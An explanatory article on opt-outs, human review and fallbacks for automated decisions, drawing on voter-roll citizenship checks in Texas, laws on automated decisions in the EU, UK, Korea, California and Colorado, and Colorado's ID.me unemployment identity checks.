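# Human Alternatives and Opt-Outs from Automated Decisions in Elections, Insurance Fraud Detection and Healthcare

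## What opt-outs, human review and fallbacks are

An opt-out is a person's choice, before an automated decision is made, to have people handle their case instead of software. Human review is a person's reconsideration of an automated result, before or after it takes effect. A fallback is the procedure used when the software fails, makes an error or has its result challenged. These arrangements matter because governments and companies now use software to help decide whether a ballot counts, whether an unemployed worker keeps a benefit and whether an insurer pays for a treatment.

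An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or supplies a score, match or recommendation on which a decision is based. It need not use artificial intelligence. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) defines the term about as broadly, to include any software that helps to make a decision, even if it only compares records. This policy paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy discusses voting, unemployment insurance and healthcare together.

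### One case from start to finish

Anthony Nel lost his Texas voter registration in 2025 because of a comparison of records, according to *Declaration of Anthony Nel* (Nel, 2026), his sworn statement for a federal lawsuit. Nel moved from South Africa to the United States at eight and became a citizen in 2013, at sixteen, when his parents naturalized. He had voted in Texas since 2016. His case went through six stages that recur in elections, benefits and healthcare: entry, automated result, notice, the person's response, human review, and correction of the record.

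Texas officials announced in the Secretary of State's press release *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* (2025) that they had run the state's entire voter list, more than 18 million people, through a federal system called SAVE. Agencies had previously used SAVE to check, one person at a time, whether someone born abroad qualified for certain government benefits. According to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security opened it to bulk searches in 2025 and linked it to Social Security records. Nobody asked Nel whether he agreed to the search, and he had no way to decline it.

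The automated result was a flag, which marks a person or case as suspect, mismatched or ineligible. Texas had 2,724 of them. Nel had obtained his Social Security number in 2012, a year before he became a citizen, and the Social Security Administration still listed him as a noncitizen. He knew of no duty to update the entry. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reported that the agency that runs SAVE warns in its own fact sheet that the system may fail to confirm people who acquired citizenship through their parents.

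Denton County notified Nel in a letter dated October 21, 2025. He had 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration. Nothing on the envelope identified the letter as election mail.

He was slow to respond, for reasons many people would share. The only document he had from the county's list was a passport that had expired in 2023, and the renewed one did not arrive until December 10. The county would have accepted a copy by email, mail or fax, but Nel did not want to send identity papers that way. By early December he had looked himself up online and found he was no longer on the roll. The county had removed him because he had not replied. This was an adverse decision, meaning one that denies a person something, or delays, reduces or takes it away.

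Human review then went fairly smoothly. Nel emailed the county on December 3, and the elections administrator answered the next day that proof of citizenship would restore the registration. A second letter offered a hearing. He eventually showed the new passport in person and voted in the spring 2026 primary and runoff elections, NPR reported.

The county corrected its own roll, but in January 2026 Nel still expected the next bulk search to flag him because the Social Security entry that had caused the trouble was still wrong. A federal judge ruled the overhauled system unlawful that June. Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* that the Supreme Court allowed its use again in September.

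### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a flag on someone who did nothing wrong or who is eligible. How many of a system's flags are false depends on both the quality of the software and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that truly have the property the system looks for, such as fraud or noncitizenship. Every eligible person checked could be wrongly flagged, while the number of correct flags is limited by the number of ineligible people. When the property is rare, software that is right about nearly everyone can therefore still wrongly flag many people, and an overall accuracy figure will not show this.

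Voting by noncitizens is rare. By April 2026 officials had run more than 60 million voters through SAVE and flagged about 21,000 as potential noncitizens, NPR reported, and some of those flagged were citizens. Contreras (2026), in *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*, reported that Texas had confirmed 578 flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 cases for investigation. An examination of the program put the share of citizens among flagged people at 22%, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are citizens* (2026).

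The number of recipients who prove their eligibility is a minimum count of those who are eligible, since many never answer. Denton County had sent 84 notices when NPR asked about them in December 2025. Fourteen recipients had proved their citizenship. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, so the county had registered them in error, and none of them had voted. The other 56 lost their registrations because the county did not receive proof in time, and five of their notices came back as undeliverable. Nel was among the 56, and the totals did not distinguish him from a noncitizen who had thrown the letter away.

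### Four arrangements that people confuse

An opt-out lets someone avoid the automated system beforehand, human review has a person check the case before an adverse decision, an appeal lets someone contest the decision afterwards, and a fallback replaces the system during an outage. All four involve a person, but each addresses a different failure, so having one is little help to someone who needs another.

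An opt-out is for people who cannot use an automated system, such as an applicant without a smartphone, or who have good reason to expect it will misjudge them, such as a voter whose handwriting has changed through illness. A person who opts out gets a human alternative, a process in which people make the decision instead. That process can still include checks. If Texas had offered an opt-out, a clerk could have checked Nel's citizenship by hand. But an opt-out only helps people who know in advance that the software may fail them, and Nel did not know. Opt-outs are also awkward in systems meant to catch cheats, because cheats would opt out if the human process were any less thorough.

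A check before the adverse decision can catch a wrong result before it hurts anyone, and the person affected may never hear about it. Texas had such a check on paper. Its agreement with the federal agency called for additional verification before anyone contacted a voter, and the Secretary of State told counties to treat the flags as weak matches and investigate. The head of the county election officials' association, who had been in touch with 112 counties, told NPR that most had relied on mailed notices. A letter demanding documents is a poor substitute for official verification, because it leaves the investigating to the person under suspicion. Officials in Travis County found that a quarter of the voters flagged there had registered at the driver's license office, where applicants are supposed to show proof of citizenship that stays on file. The Secretary of State's office had not compared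 its list with those files. SAVE has second and third stages of review, but not for searches by Social Security number, which is how states check their voter rolls.

An appeal deals with a decision that has already taken effect. The person has to learn of the decision, understand it, find evidence and reach someone with the power to change the outcome. Nel managed this partly because he kept checking his registration and had about three months before the March primary. According to the Texas Secretary of State, Texas also reinstates voters at the polling place, but only if they bring proof of citizenship, such as a passport.

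The harm from waiting for an appeal depends on interim protection, a rule that keeps a benefit, vote or treatment in place until a person has reviewed the case. Texas gave Nel a 30-day delay, then cancelled the registration without waiting for a person to review it. A provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have confirmed that the voter is eligible, preserves a vote in this way. Interim protection is harder to provide in healthcare because insurers often require prior authorization, an approval that the patient must obtain before a treatment is covered. A patient waiting for a first approval has no covered treatment yet to keep in place.

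A backup is for when a system gives no answer. The White House gave the example of a building manager who can open a door when the card reader fails. Nobody is disputing a judgment, so the person stepping in must be able to do the task by other means but needs little skill in weighing evidence. A backup would not have helped Nel, because SAVE was running when it flagged him. The White House used "fallback" for outages, errors and appeals alike, so readers can easily mistake an outage plan for a remedy for errors.

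### The fifth principle of the Blueprint

The White House published the Blueprint in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. Its first four principles concern safety, discrimination, data privacy and notice. The fifth, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", covers both opt-outs and remedies. Under it, people should be able to opt out "where appropriate", but the statement of the principle does not apply that qualifier to their access to timely human consideration when a system fails, makes an error or is challenged.

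Under the White House's Blueprint, whether an opt-out is appropriate depends on "reasonable expectations in a given context", with a focus on broad accessibility and on protecting the public from especially harmful impacts. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy objected that the Blueprint does not explain when an opt-out would be appropriate. That is slightly too harsh, because the Blueprint does give a loose standard, but it is too loose to settle a disputed case. For example, a voter might reasonably expect a person to look at the file before a county cancels a registration, and the state might answer that no one expects to be excused from a check of the rolls.

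The promise that people "will not be disadvantaged" for opting out is in the explanatory text, and it also has conditions. Rights, opportunities or access must be meaningfully at stake, and there must be a reasonable expectation of an alternative. When both conditions are met, the White House wanted people to have brief, clear notice of the choice, a convenient way to make it, and a human alternative that is neither slow nor unreasonably burdensome.

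For the fallback itself it set seven tests.

| Test | What the White House asked for |
|---|---|
| Proportionate | More staff, training and oversight where the system has more power over rights, opportunities or access |
| Accessible | Easy to find and use, with testing to confirm that people who struggle with the automated system, and people with disabilities, can use it |
| Convenient | No unreasonable burden compared with the automated route |
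| Equitable | Outcomes that are equitable when compared with the automated system's, and equitable access for underserved communities |
| Timely | Speed that suits the particular system; in time-critical systems, help at once or, where possible, before the harm |
| Effective | A new decision that takes effect throughout the system, reverses earlier consequences and guards against the same error in future |
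| Maintained | Support for as long as the automated system stays in use |

The White House lists voting systems as time-critical, along with critical parts of healthcare and anything that can withhold wages. Effectiveness is probably the hardest test to pass. Denton County could reverse its own decision about Nel, but it could not prevent a repeat because it did not control the federal record behind the flag.

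The White House also asked for regular training against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In sensitive domains such as health, employment and criminal justice, it wanted a person to consider any high-risk decision before the system acts. It asked organizations to publish figures on who chooses a human alternative and on average and maximum wait times.

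Five examples show what can go wrong with automated systems. Software that compares signatures on mail ballots is less reliable for some voters, including people with disabilities and people who have changed their names. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and no human alternative was readily available. Michigan's fraud detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people, who then had wages withheld and tax refunds seized without human review. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and doctors were afraid to override the software. A large corporation let an automated system fire workers with no human review or appeal.

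The Michigan example concerns unemployment insurance, a public benefit for people who have lost their jobs. Private insurers also screen claims for fraud, but the example doesn't cover them. Of the five examples, only Colorado's involved the lack of an opt-out, a way to avoid the software at the start. In the other four, the problem was whether a person could correct a result and would do so.

The White House gave three examples of good practice. Healthcare "navigators" are trained people who help consumers enroll online. Customer service lines pass callers from a chatbot to a human agent. At least 24 states had laws on ballot curing, which lets a voter fix a missing or mismatched signature so that a mail ballot counts.

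The Blueprint was never binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated in a disclaimer that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no enforceable right, so anyone who wants to insist on a human decision needs a statute, a regulation or a constitutional claim. The web version is now in an archive of the Biden White House, labeled "frozen in time".

Parts of the Blueprint became binding on federal agencies for a while. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, traced how the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies run, carried several of its practices into a 2024 memo, sometimes nearly word for word. Friedler helped write the Blueprint, so this is an insider's account, though it rests on a comparison of the texts. The memo required agencies to offer an opt-out from certain AI-enabled decisions,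 notify people harmed by a decision, and provide human consideration and a remedy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced that memo in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst found that the new memo dropped the opt-out and the individual notice but kept the processes for remedy and appeal. The new memo also removed election integrity and voting infrastructure from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

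## Legal rights to refuse an automated decision

No federal statute gives Americans a general right to refuse an automated decision. Lawmakers in Europe, Asia and a few American states have passed three kinds of laws on the subject. Some prohibit organizations from letting software alone make an important decision unless an exception applies. Others allow the software to decide unless a person opts out. The rest allow the automated decision but give the person a human review afterwards.

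| Law | What the person gets | Trigger | Main exceptions | Time limit | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation | No decision by software alone | Legal or similarly significant effect | Contract, legal authorization, explicit consent | One month to answer a request, extendable by two | National data protection authorities and courts |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human review afterwards | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Stricter rules for sensitive data | No fixed number of days for the review | Data protection regulator and courts |
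| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | Refusal on request | Fully automated decision with a significant effect on rights or duties | Consent, law, contract | 30 days, extendable | Personal Information Protection Commission |
| California, privacy regulations | Opt-out or human appeal | Significant decision without human involvement | Human appeal; some hiring, admissions and work decisions | 15 business days to stop after an opt-out | State privacy agency and attorney general |
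| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Human review afterwards, if commercially reasonable | Adverse decision that software materially influenced | Fraud prevention, most healthcare, many insurers | 30 days for notice; 45 for review in the draft rules | Attorney general only |
| US agencies, 2024 memo | Opt-out where practicable, and human consideration | AI that affects rights | Fraud detection, cybersecurity, criminal investigation; waivers | None in days | The agencies themselves |
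| US agencies, 2025 memo | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | High-impact AI | Waivers | None in days | The agencies themselves |

### The European ban

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them about as seriously. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

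The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which an organization can break even if nobody complains. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. The article's wording sounds like an opt-out, and lawyers had long disagreed about whether a person had to object before it applied.

Exceptions narrow this ban considerably. An organization may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result, which is roughly what a law on human review would require.

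The SCHUFA case began when a lender turned down a woman with a poor credit score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that without this reading the applicant would have nobody to question, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

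The ruling matters beyond credit because organizations often buy a score from one company and leave the last step to their own staff. Whether it applies depends on how heavily they rely on the score. A lender that treats the score as one of several factors may fall outside the ruling, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the lender's staff followed the score in practice.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the cases in which software may decide alone. The same three exceptions would remain. One covers decisions "necessary" for a contract, and regulators have read that word strictly, so they count a workable human process against the company. The proposal would let an organization rely on this exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments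 agree on a text.

### Opting out on request

South Korea's right to refuse fully automated decisions took effect in March 2024. If someone validly refuses a decision, the organization must either not apply it or have a person make it again. The right does not cover decisions based on consent, a statute or a contract, for which people can only ask for an explanation or a review. It also excludes automated decisions by government agencies under the country's general administrative law. Since most loans rest on a contract or consent, and most benefits on a statute, Koreans can refuse relatively few of the decisions in this field.

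California comes closest to a true opt-out, although a business can avoid it in two ways. Regulations under the state's privacy law apply to businesses' automated decisions from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for a privacy professionals' association, compares them with Colorado's law. California's regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, but not insurance or public benefits, which Colorado's law includes. Before collecting people's data, a business must tell them that they can opt out, how to do it, and how it will make the decision if they do.

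A business can avoid the rules by involving a person in the decision. The regulations apply only to software that substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explained that a decision falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. On paper, these conditions exclude a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen, but the business first judges for itself whether its reviewers meet them, and a regulator may never check.

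A business that lets software decide alone can still avoid offering an opt-out by letting consumers appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The business, not the consumer, chooses between the two. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal, because it requires human review only when someone is refused and objects, while an opt-out requires a human process for everyone who asks, including people the software would have approved. Someone who expects the software to misjudge them would then have to wait for its decision before objecting.

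Some gaps come from the underlying privacy law. It covers businesses with annual revenue of about $28 million or more, those that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing data. It does not cover government agencies, so the regulations could not have helped a voter like Nel even if he had lived in California. It also exempts personal data governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, which excludes many ordinary bank loans even though the regulations list lending.

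Larger businesses will have to publish yearly figures on opt-out requests, according to *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*, a summary by the privacy software company Sourcepoint. Those figures should eventually show how many people use the right where a business offers it.

The Office of Management and Budget's 2024 memo, M-24-10, required federal agencies to let people opt out of AI in favor of a human alternative, but only "where practicable". The requirement lasted about a year. Agencies had to make the opt-out prominent and accessible, but they did not have to offer it when they used the AI solely to detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. A program that screened benefit claims only for fraud would therefore have been exempt. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive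 the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency.

The 2025 replacement, M-25-21, dropped the opt-out but kept human review and appeal when appropriate. Both memos are instructions from one part of the executive branch to the rest, and a person an agency wrongly refuses cannot sue under either. Constitutional due process binds agencies and is a separate source of rights.

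### Human review afterwards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has now mostly abandoned the ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with provisions that took effect in February 2026. An organization may now let software make most significant decisions on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

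The British safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation, which gives them considerable control over how many people the safeguards protect.

Colorado's law applies in more circumstances. The state passed the country's first broad AI statute in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, reported that the governor signed the new version on May 14, 2026, and that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay its start. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as January 1, 2027.

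The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes duties on a company when software "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring the person. A company therefore cannot avoid these duties by having an employee sign off on a score, as it might try to do in Britain or California. The law contains no opt-out. A company must post a notice that it uses such software, and if the decision goes against someone, it must send them an explanation within 30 days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable.

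Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition of that review, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, training for the task and enough information to understand what the software does and which factors mattered. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the software's output.

The state attorney general must set the remaining details by rule before the law takes effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed a first draft in August 2026 and took comments until late October. That draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), called for a reviewer who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person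 who had. Software could not assist in the review. The company would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review, and would suspend the adverse decision during the review where possible.

The draft also tried to define "commercially reasonable". A company would weigh seven factors, including the size of the harm, whether it was reversible, the cost of review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, the rules would presume that review was reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law gave the example of a landlord who declines to renew a tenant's lease because software counted rule violations, even though an investigation had already cleared her of them. Rerunning the software would not help because it would still lack the investigation's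 result, so a person would have to read her evidence.

Business groups objected to much of this. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, asked that companies be allowed to deny human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, when reassessment would be commercially unreasonable and the company had explained the criteria. This argument has some force when a decision depends on a simple cutoff, because a reviewer who has confirmed the number has little left to do. But a high-volume system also makes many errors, and an applicant who reads the criteria still cannot tell whether the company applied them to the right data.

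The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on October 6. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft's section on human review was still more prescriptive than the statute. He also objected to a new presumption that software influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the outcome agreed with it. He argued that the presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same answer independently, so companies would have less reason to use trained reviewers.

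This is a fair point about causation, since agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption would have modest consequences. A company could rebut it with evidence of an independent review, and if that failed, the company would owe the applicant a notice and perhaps a second review. Without some presumption, an applicant would need to show what an employee was thinking.

The exemptions are a more serious limit. The definition of a consequential decision excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification. Most hospitals, doctors and health insurers are exempt because federal health privacy law covers them. The statute also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on their use of algorithms. It covers decisions about public benefits but not voting. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the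 privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the law for exempting many of the industries most likely to use such software.

Enforcement is limited as well. Only the attorney general can act on a violation, and usually must first give the company 60 days to fix it. The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take two fifths of one full-time job. Crenshaw reported that the attorney general's office told businesses in October that it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but he wanted a binding delay of at least a year instead. A person who asks for a review and gets no answer can complain, but cannot sue the company under this law.

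### One loan refusal in Germany and Colorado

Suppose Dana applies online for a personal loan in January 2027. The lender's software rejects everyone below a cutoff score, and no employee sees the application. Her score is low because a credit agency has recorded a stranger's unpaid debt under her name.

In Germany, the score is itself an automated decision because the lender relies on it so heavily. The credit agency and the lender each need an exception, and if either has none, it broke the law as soon as it used the software on Dana. If the lender relies on the contract exception, she can demand that an employee consider her case and her account of the debt. The lender has a month to respond, or three if the case is complex. She can separately require the agency to correct the record. A new consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, also gives borrowers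 a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing. If all this fails, Dana can complain to a data protection authority or sue for compensation.

In Colorado, the initial refusal is lawful. The lender has up to 30 days to send Dana its explanation, which it can combine with the notice that federal credit law already requires. She asks for her data, finds the debt and disputes it. Under the August draft, her word would be enough to establish the error if the lender had obtained the entry from someone else and had no documents to support it. The lender would then have to repeat the decision with the correct data. If she asked for human review on the day the notice arrived, she could wait until 75 days after the refusal for an answer. The draft rule on suspending a decision would not help her, because the refusal of a loan she never had cannot be suspended.

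So in both places Dana probably gets a fresh decision based on accurate data, though in Colorado she cannot go to court if the lender ignores this law.

The outcomes differ even more when the data are accurate. Suppose Dana missed payments during a year of cancer treatment and has since returned to work. In Germany she can explain this to a person with the authority to change the result. In Colorado, whether she can do so depends on which part of the draft the lender follows. The Colorado Department of Law wrote that an unusual situation would likely call for a review of the person's own evidence. But it also gave an example in which a shopper is refused a store credit card, and the reviewer only checks that the software worked and that the score was under the limit. Most lenders would presumably prefer to treat Dana like the shopper. Under the change SIFMA wants, a lender could sometimes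 decline to do even that check.

Neither law entitles her to the loan. A German loan officer can listen to her and refuse again. Colorado's law protects her better in one situation. If an employee had weighed the score with her income and bank records before refusing, Colorado's right to review could still apply, but Article 22 might not, because software would not have decided alone.

### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

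Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a general right to have a human make the decision is not justified. He considered four possible grounds for such a right. The first is that people might be more accurate than machines, but often they are not, and human officials have their own biases. The second is that a person might want to take part in the decision and hear reasons for it, but many human decisions offer neither, and a government can build both into an automated process. The third is some critics' objection that software treats people as members of a group, but human judgment also relies on generalizations. The fourth is that automated decisions can harm people other than their subjects, but Huq thought a right held by the individual subject was a poor way to deal with such harm.

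He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Governments would have to test and adjust their software to meet standards of accuracy, privacy and equal treatment. In his view, the real limits on automation are technical, because some questions are unsuitable for prediction from data.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, law professors at Colorado and Berkeley, defended a different right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They observed that American proposals for regulating AI focused on testing and overseeing whole systems, and argued that individuals also need a way to challenge their own results. They drew on the American tradition of due process and on Article 22. They explained that a right to contest can use detailed rules or general standards, and can cover procedure alone or also include a legal test of what counts as a wrong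 decision. Colorado's draft rules are detailed about procedure but do not include a test reviewers can use to decide when refusing a loan is wrong. The GDPR's right to contest is a general standard that specifies almost no procedure.

These positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Huq mainly argues against the claim that a person should decide because people decide better. Kaminski and Urban's right to contest does not depend on that claim, since it is compatible with software making every initial decision.

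Nel's case is awkward for Huq's argument because the error was in the federal record, so better matching software would still have flagged Nel. Testing can estimate how many flags are wrong, but identifying which ones requires evidence that often only the flagged person has. Huq could reply that a well-designed automated process would ask for this evidence and use it. That may be true when the evidence is a passport, but it is less convincing for Dana's year of illness, where somebody has to judge whether an explanation the software never considered should matter.

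Huq's argument counts equally against a right to contest. Such a right does not help people who cannot answer the letter or never receive it, as with the Denton County notices that came back undeliverable. People with time, documents and confidence will use the right most. A successful challenge fixes one case but may leave the fault in place for everyone else, whereas an audit could find the fault before anyone had to complain. Human review helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which is an empirical question that neither article settles.

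The stronger case is therefore for having both testing and a right to contest decisions, and Kaminski and Urban presented their proposed right as an addition to oversight of whole systems. Testing should reduce the number of wrong decisions, including those that nobody challenges, while contesting deals with errors that testing cannot detect. The two can also inform each other. Colorado's August draft would make companies record whether each reviewer upheld, changed or overrode the software's result, and an auditor could use those records to find errors that reviewers had repeatedly overturned.

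## What people lose when they opt out

An opt-out carries no penalty if the people who use it fare no worse than similar people who stay with the automated system. The White House wanted organizations to report the extra burden of choosing a human alternative, but did not say how to measure it. Six comparisons would cover most of that burden.

| Measure | What to compare between the two groups |
|---|---|
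| Waiting time | Minutes in a queue, and days until a decision or payment |
| Money | Fees, travel, unpaid time off work, the price of a required device |
| Effort | Forms, calls, visits and repeated attempts |
| Approval | Share of eligible people who get what they applied for |
| Accuracy | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals |
| Suspicion | Extra questioning, searches and fraud checks |

A formal penalty is one written into the rules, such as a fee for applying on paper or a refusal to serve anyone without an online account. A practical penalty comes from the way an organization runs the human alternative. The queue may be longer, the office may be two hours away, or the staff may never mention the option. Practical penalties are harder to find because they aren't in the rules, but they can cost more. Many people would rather pay a $10 fee than lose a day's wages traveling to an office.

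Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, divide administrative burdens into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Having to discover an option that nobody mentions is a learning cost, travel is a compliance cost, and fear of an official's reaction is a psychological cost.

The evaluator should also set a margin for "no worse" in advance, such as one extra day for a payment. Otherwise, a small study could find no statistically significant difference without ruling out a delay of weeks. An opt-out passes only if the study can rule out a difference larger than the margin.

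### Comparing like with like

A simple comparison of people who opt out with people who don't can mislead because the two groups differ in other ways. About 15% of Americans had no smartphone in 2021, and the Associated Press' *System for unemployment benefits exposes digital divide* noted that older adults, Black and Latino people and lower-income people were overrepresented among them. People with disabilities or complicated records also have more reason to avoid the software.

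Suppose a simple case takes two days and a complex one takes ten, whichever route the applicant chooses. If 10% of those who stay have complex cases, their average wait is 2.8 days. If 80% of those who opt out have complex cases, theirs is 8.4 days. Opting out appears to add more than five days, although it doesn't lengthen any applicant's wait.

An average based on completed cases can also understate the harm, because it omits the people who suffered most, the applicants who abandoned a long queue and never got a decision.

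An agency can deal with both problems by randomly choosing which applicants to tell about the opt-out. It might send half of them a letter explaining the human route, then compare everyone who got the letter with everyone who did not, whichever route they chose. Suppose 12% of the first group and 2% of the second opt out, and the average waits are 10.5 and 10 days. The letter moved an extra 10% of people to the human route and raised the average wait by half a day, so opting out lengthened those people's waits by an average of about 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 days. This calculation assumes that the letter affected waits only by changing which route people chose. It also applies only to people who opted out because of the letter, who may differ from those who would have opted out anyway.

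If an agency cannot randomize, a researcher can match each person who opted out with someone who stayed and had the same type of claim, age, documents and application date. Matching is cheaper, but it cannot account for differences that the files don't record. For example, someone who opts out because she suspects an error in her record may look identical in those files to someone whose record is correct.

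A third method uses trained testers, who apply with equivalent documents through randomly assigned routes and record what happens, much as fair-housing groups send matched pairs of renters to the same landlord. Testers can detect rudeness and wrong advice, which agency records rarely show. They are harder to use for benefits, because a fictitious claim is normally illegal unless the agency has authorized it.

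### Colorado's identity checks

In April 2021, Colorado extended a new identity check to everyone on unemployment benefits, more than 200,000 people, according to CPR News' *What To Know Now That Everyone On Colorado Unemployment Has To Use* (2021). A private company, ID.me, ran the check, using software to compare claimants' smartphone face scans with photographs they uploaded of their identity documents. People the software could not verify had to make a video call to a "trusted referee" working for ID.me. The call was more a fallback than an opt-out, but it shows that a human route can burden the people who use it.

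The state's labor department told The Colorado Sun (2021) that about 85% of claimants finished in five to 15 minutes without staff involvement. The rest had to wait for a referee. The estimated wait was more than five hours at the end of March and about two hours by early May, after ID.me had hired 100 more people. Claimants who left the page and returned later lost their place in line.

The department also said that 98% of people who had their documents in order and waited for a referee succeeded, but that figure leaves out everyone who lacked a document or gave up.

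Bill Baine, a 74-year-old tractor driver, nearly gave up on his unemployment payments, CPR News' *No Internet, No Unemployment* (2021) reported. They stopped in March 2021 after ID.me's software rejected pictures of his face. He lived in the country and had an iPhone with a weak signal. For more than two weeks, his screen showed the same estimated wait of two hours and 43 minutes. A state call center booked him an appointment at a county workforce center, but the staff there did not know how to help. A reporter then drove with him to a library and lent him a laptop. After he had waited hours in the queue, a referee looked at his driver's license, asked for personal details and cleared him in about three minutes.

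Baine lost months of payments and much of his savings, spent money on gas and made repeated attempts to complete a trivial check. Some claimants without the right technology could get an in-person appointment, but only in downtown Denver. 9News' *Without a smartphone, one woman hasn't been able to get her unemployment* described the similar case of Debra Troppman, who had a flip phone and went five weeks without benefits.

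The number of eligible people who lost money is much harder to estimate. In the three weeks after the rollout, unemployment payments fell by nearly 40% and Colorado paid about 50,000 fewer accounts, according to CPR News. Some of those accounts belonged to identity thieves, whom the state meant to block. By early May, only 12.1% of the 1.7 million people asked to verify their identities had succeeded. ID.me took this as a sign that it was scaring off criminals, and it was probably right about many of them, since the state estimated that only about 164,000 Coloradans were on unemployment at the time. But fraudsters who quit and honest claimants who could not get through look the same in the records, as with the unanswered letters in Denton County.

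Passing the check also didn't guarantee prompt payment. The state had nearly 60 other fraud alerts that could stop an account, and CBS News' *Despite Successful Identity Verification, Many Coloradans Still Not Getting Unemployment Money* found people who were still unpaid weeks or months after ID.me had verified them. A fair estimate of the time claimants lost by needing a referee would exclude these delays, because claimants faced them whether or not they needed one.

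### The dispute over ID.me

Two Democratic-led House committees examined ID.me's own data and reported the results in a press release, House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). The company sent 10% to 15% of benefit applicants to video calls. In April 2021, the average wait was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states where it verified unemployment claimants, and nearly 10 hours in North Dakota. ID.me had earlier let people book appointments, but stopped because it thought appointments were "hindering efficiency".

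In a statement to CBS News, ID.me blamed the way states introduced the checks. It said it could easily handle new claims, but several states were sending it months or even a year's worth of existing claimants at once. It also said that no other American vendor could verify people by video, so people without a credit history had no way to verify online in states that did not use ID.me. Both points have some merit, since a surge does create a backlog and the referees did help people whom an ordinary credit-record check would have rejected. But a temporary surge is also a good reason to keep appointments, which would have spared people hours in front of a screen even without reducing the number of calls.

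New Jersey was the exception, with claimants waiting an average of six minutes for a video call that month. The state had also hired another company that verified people in person. The committees took this as evidence for in-person options, but it is only suggestive, because New Jersey may have sent ID.me fewer or easier cases, or sent them earlier. An in-person option could still plausibly shorten the video queue by removing the people who struggle most with technology.

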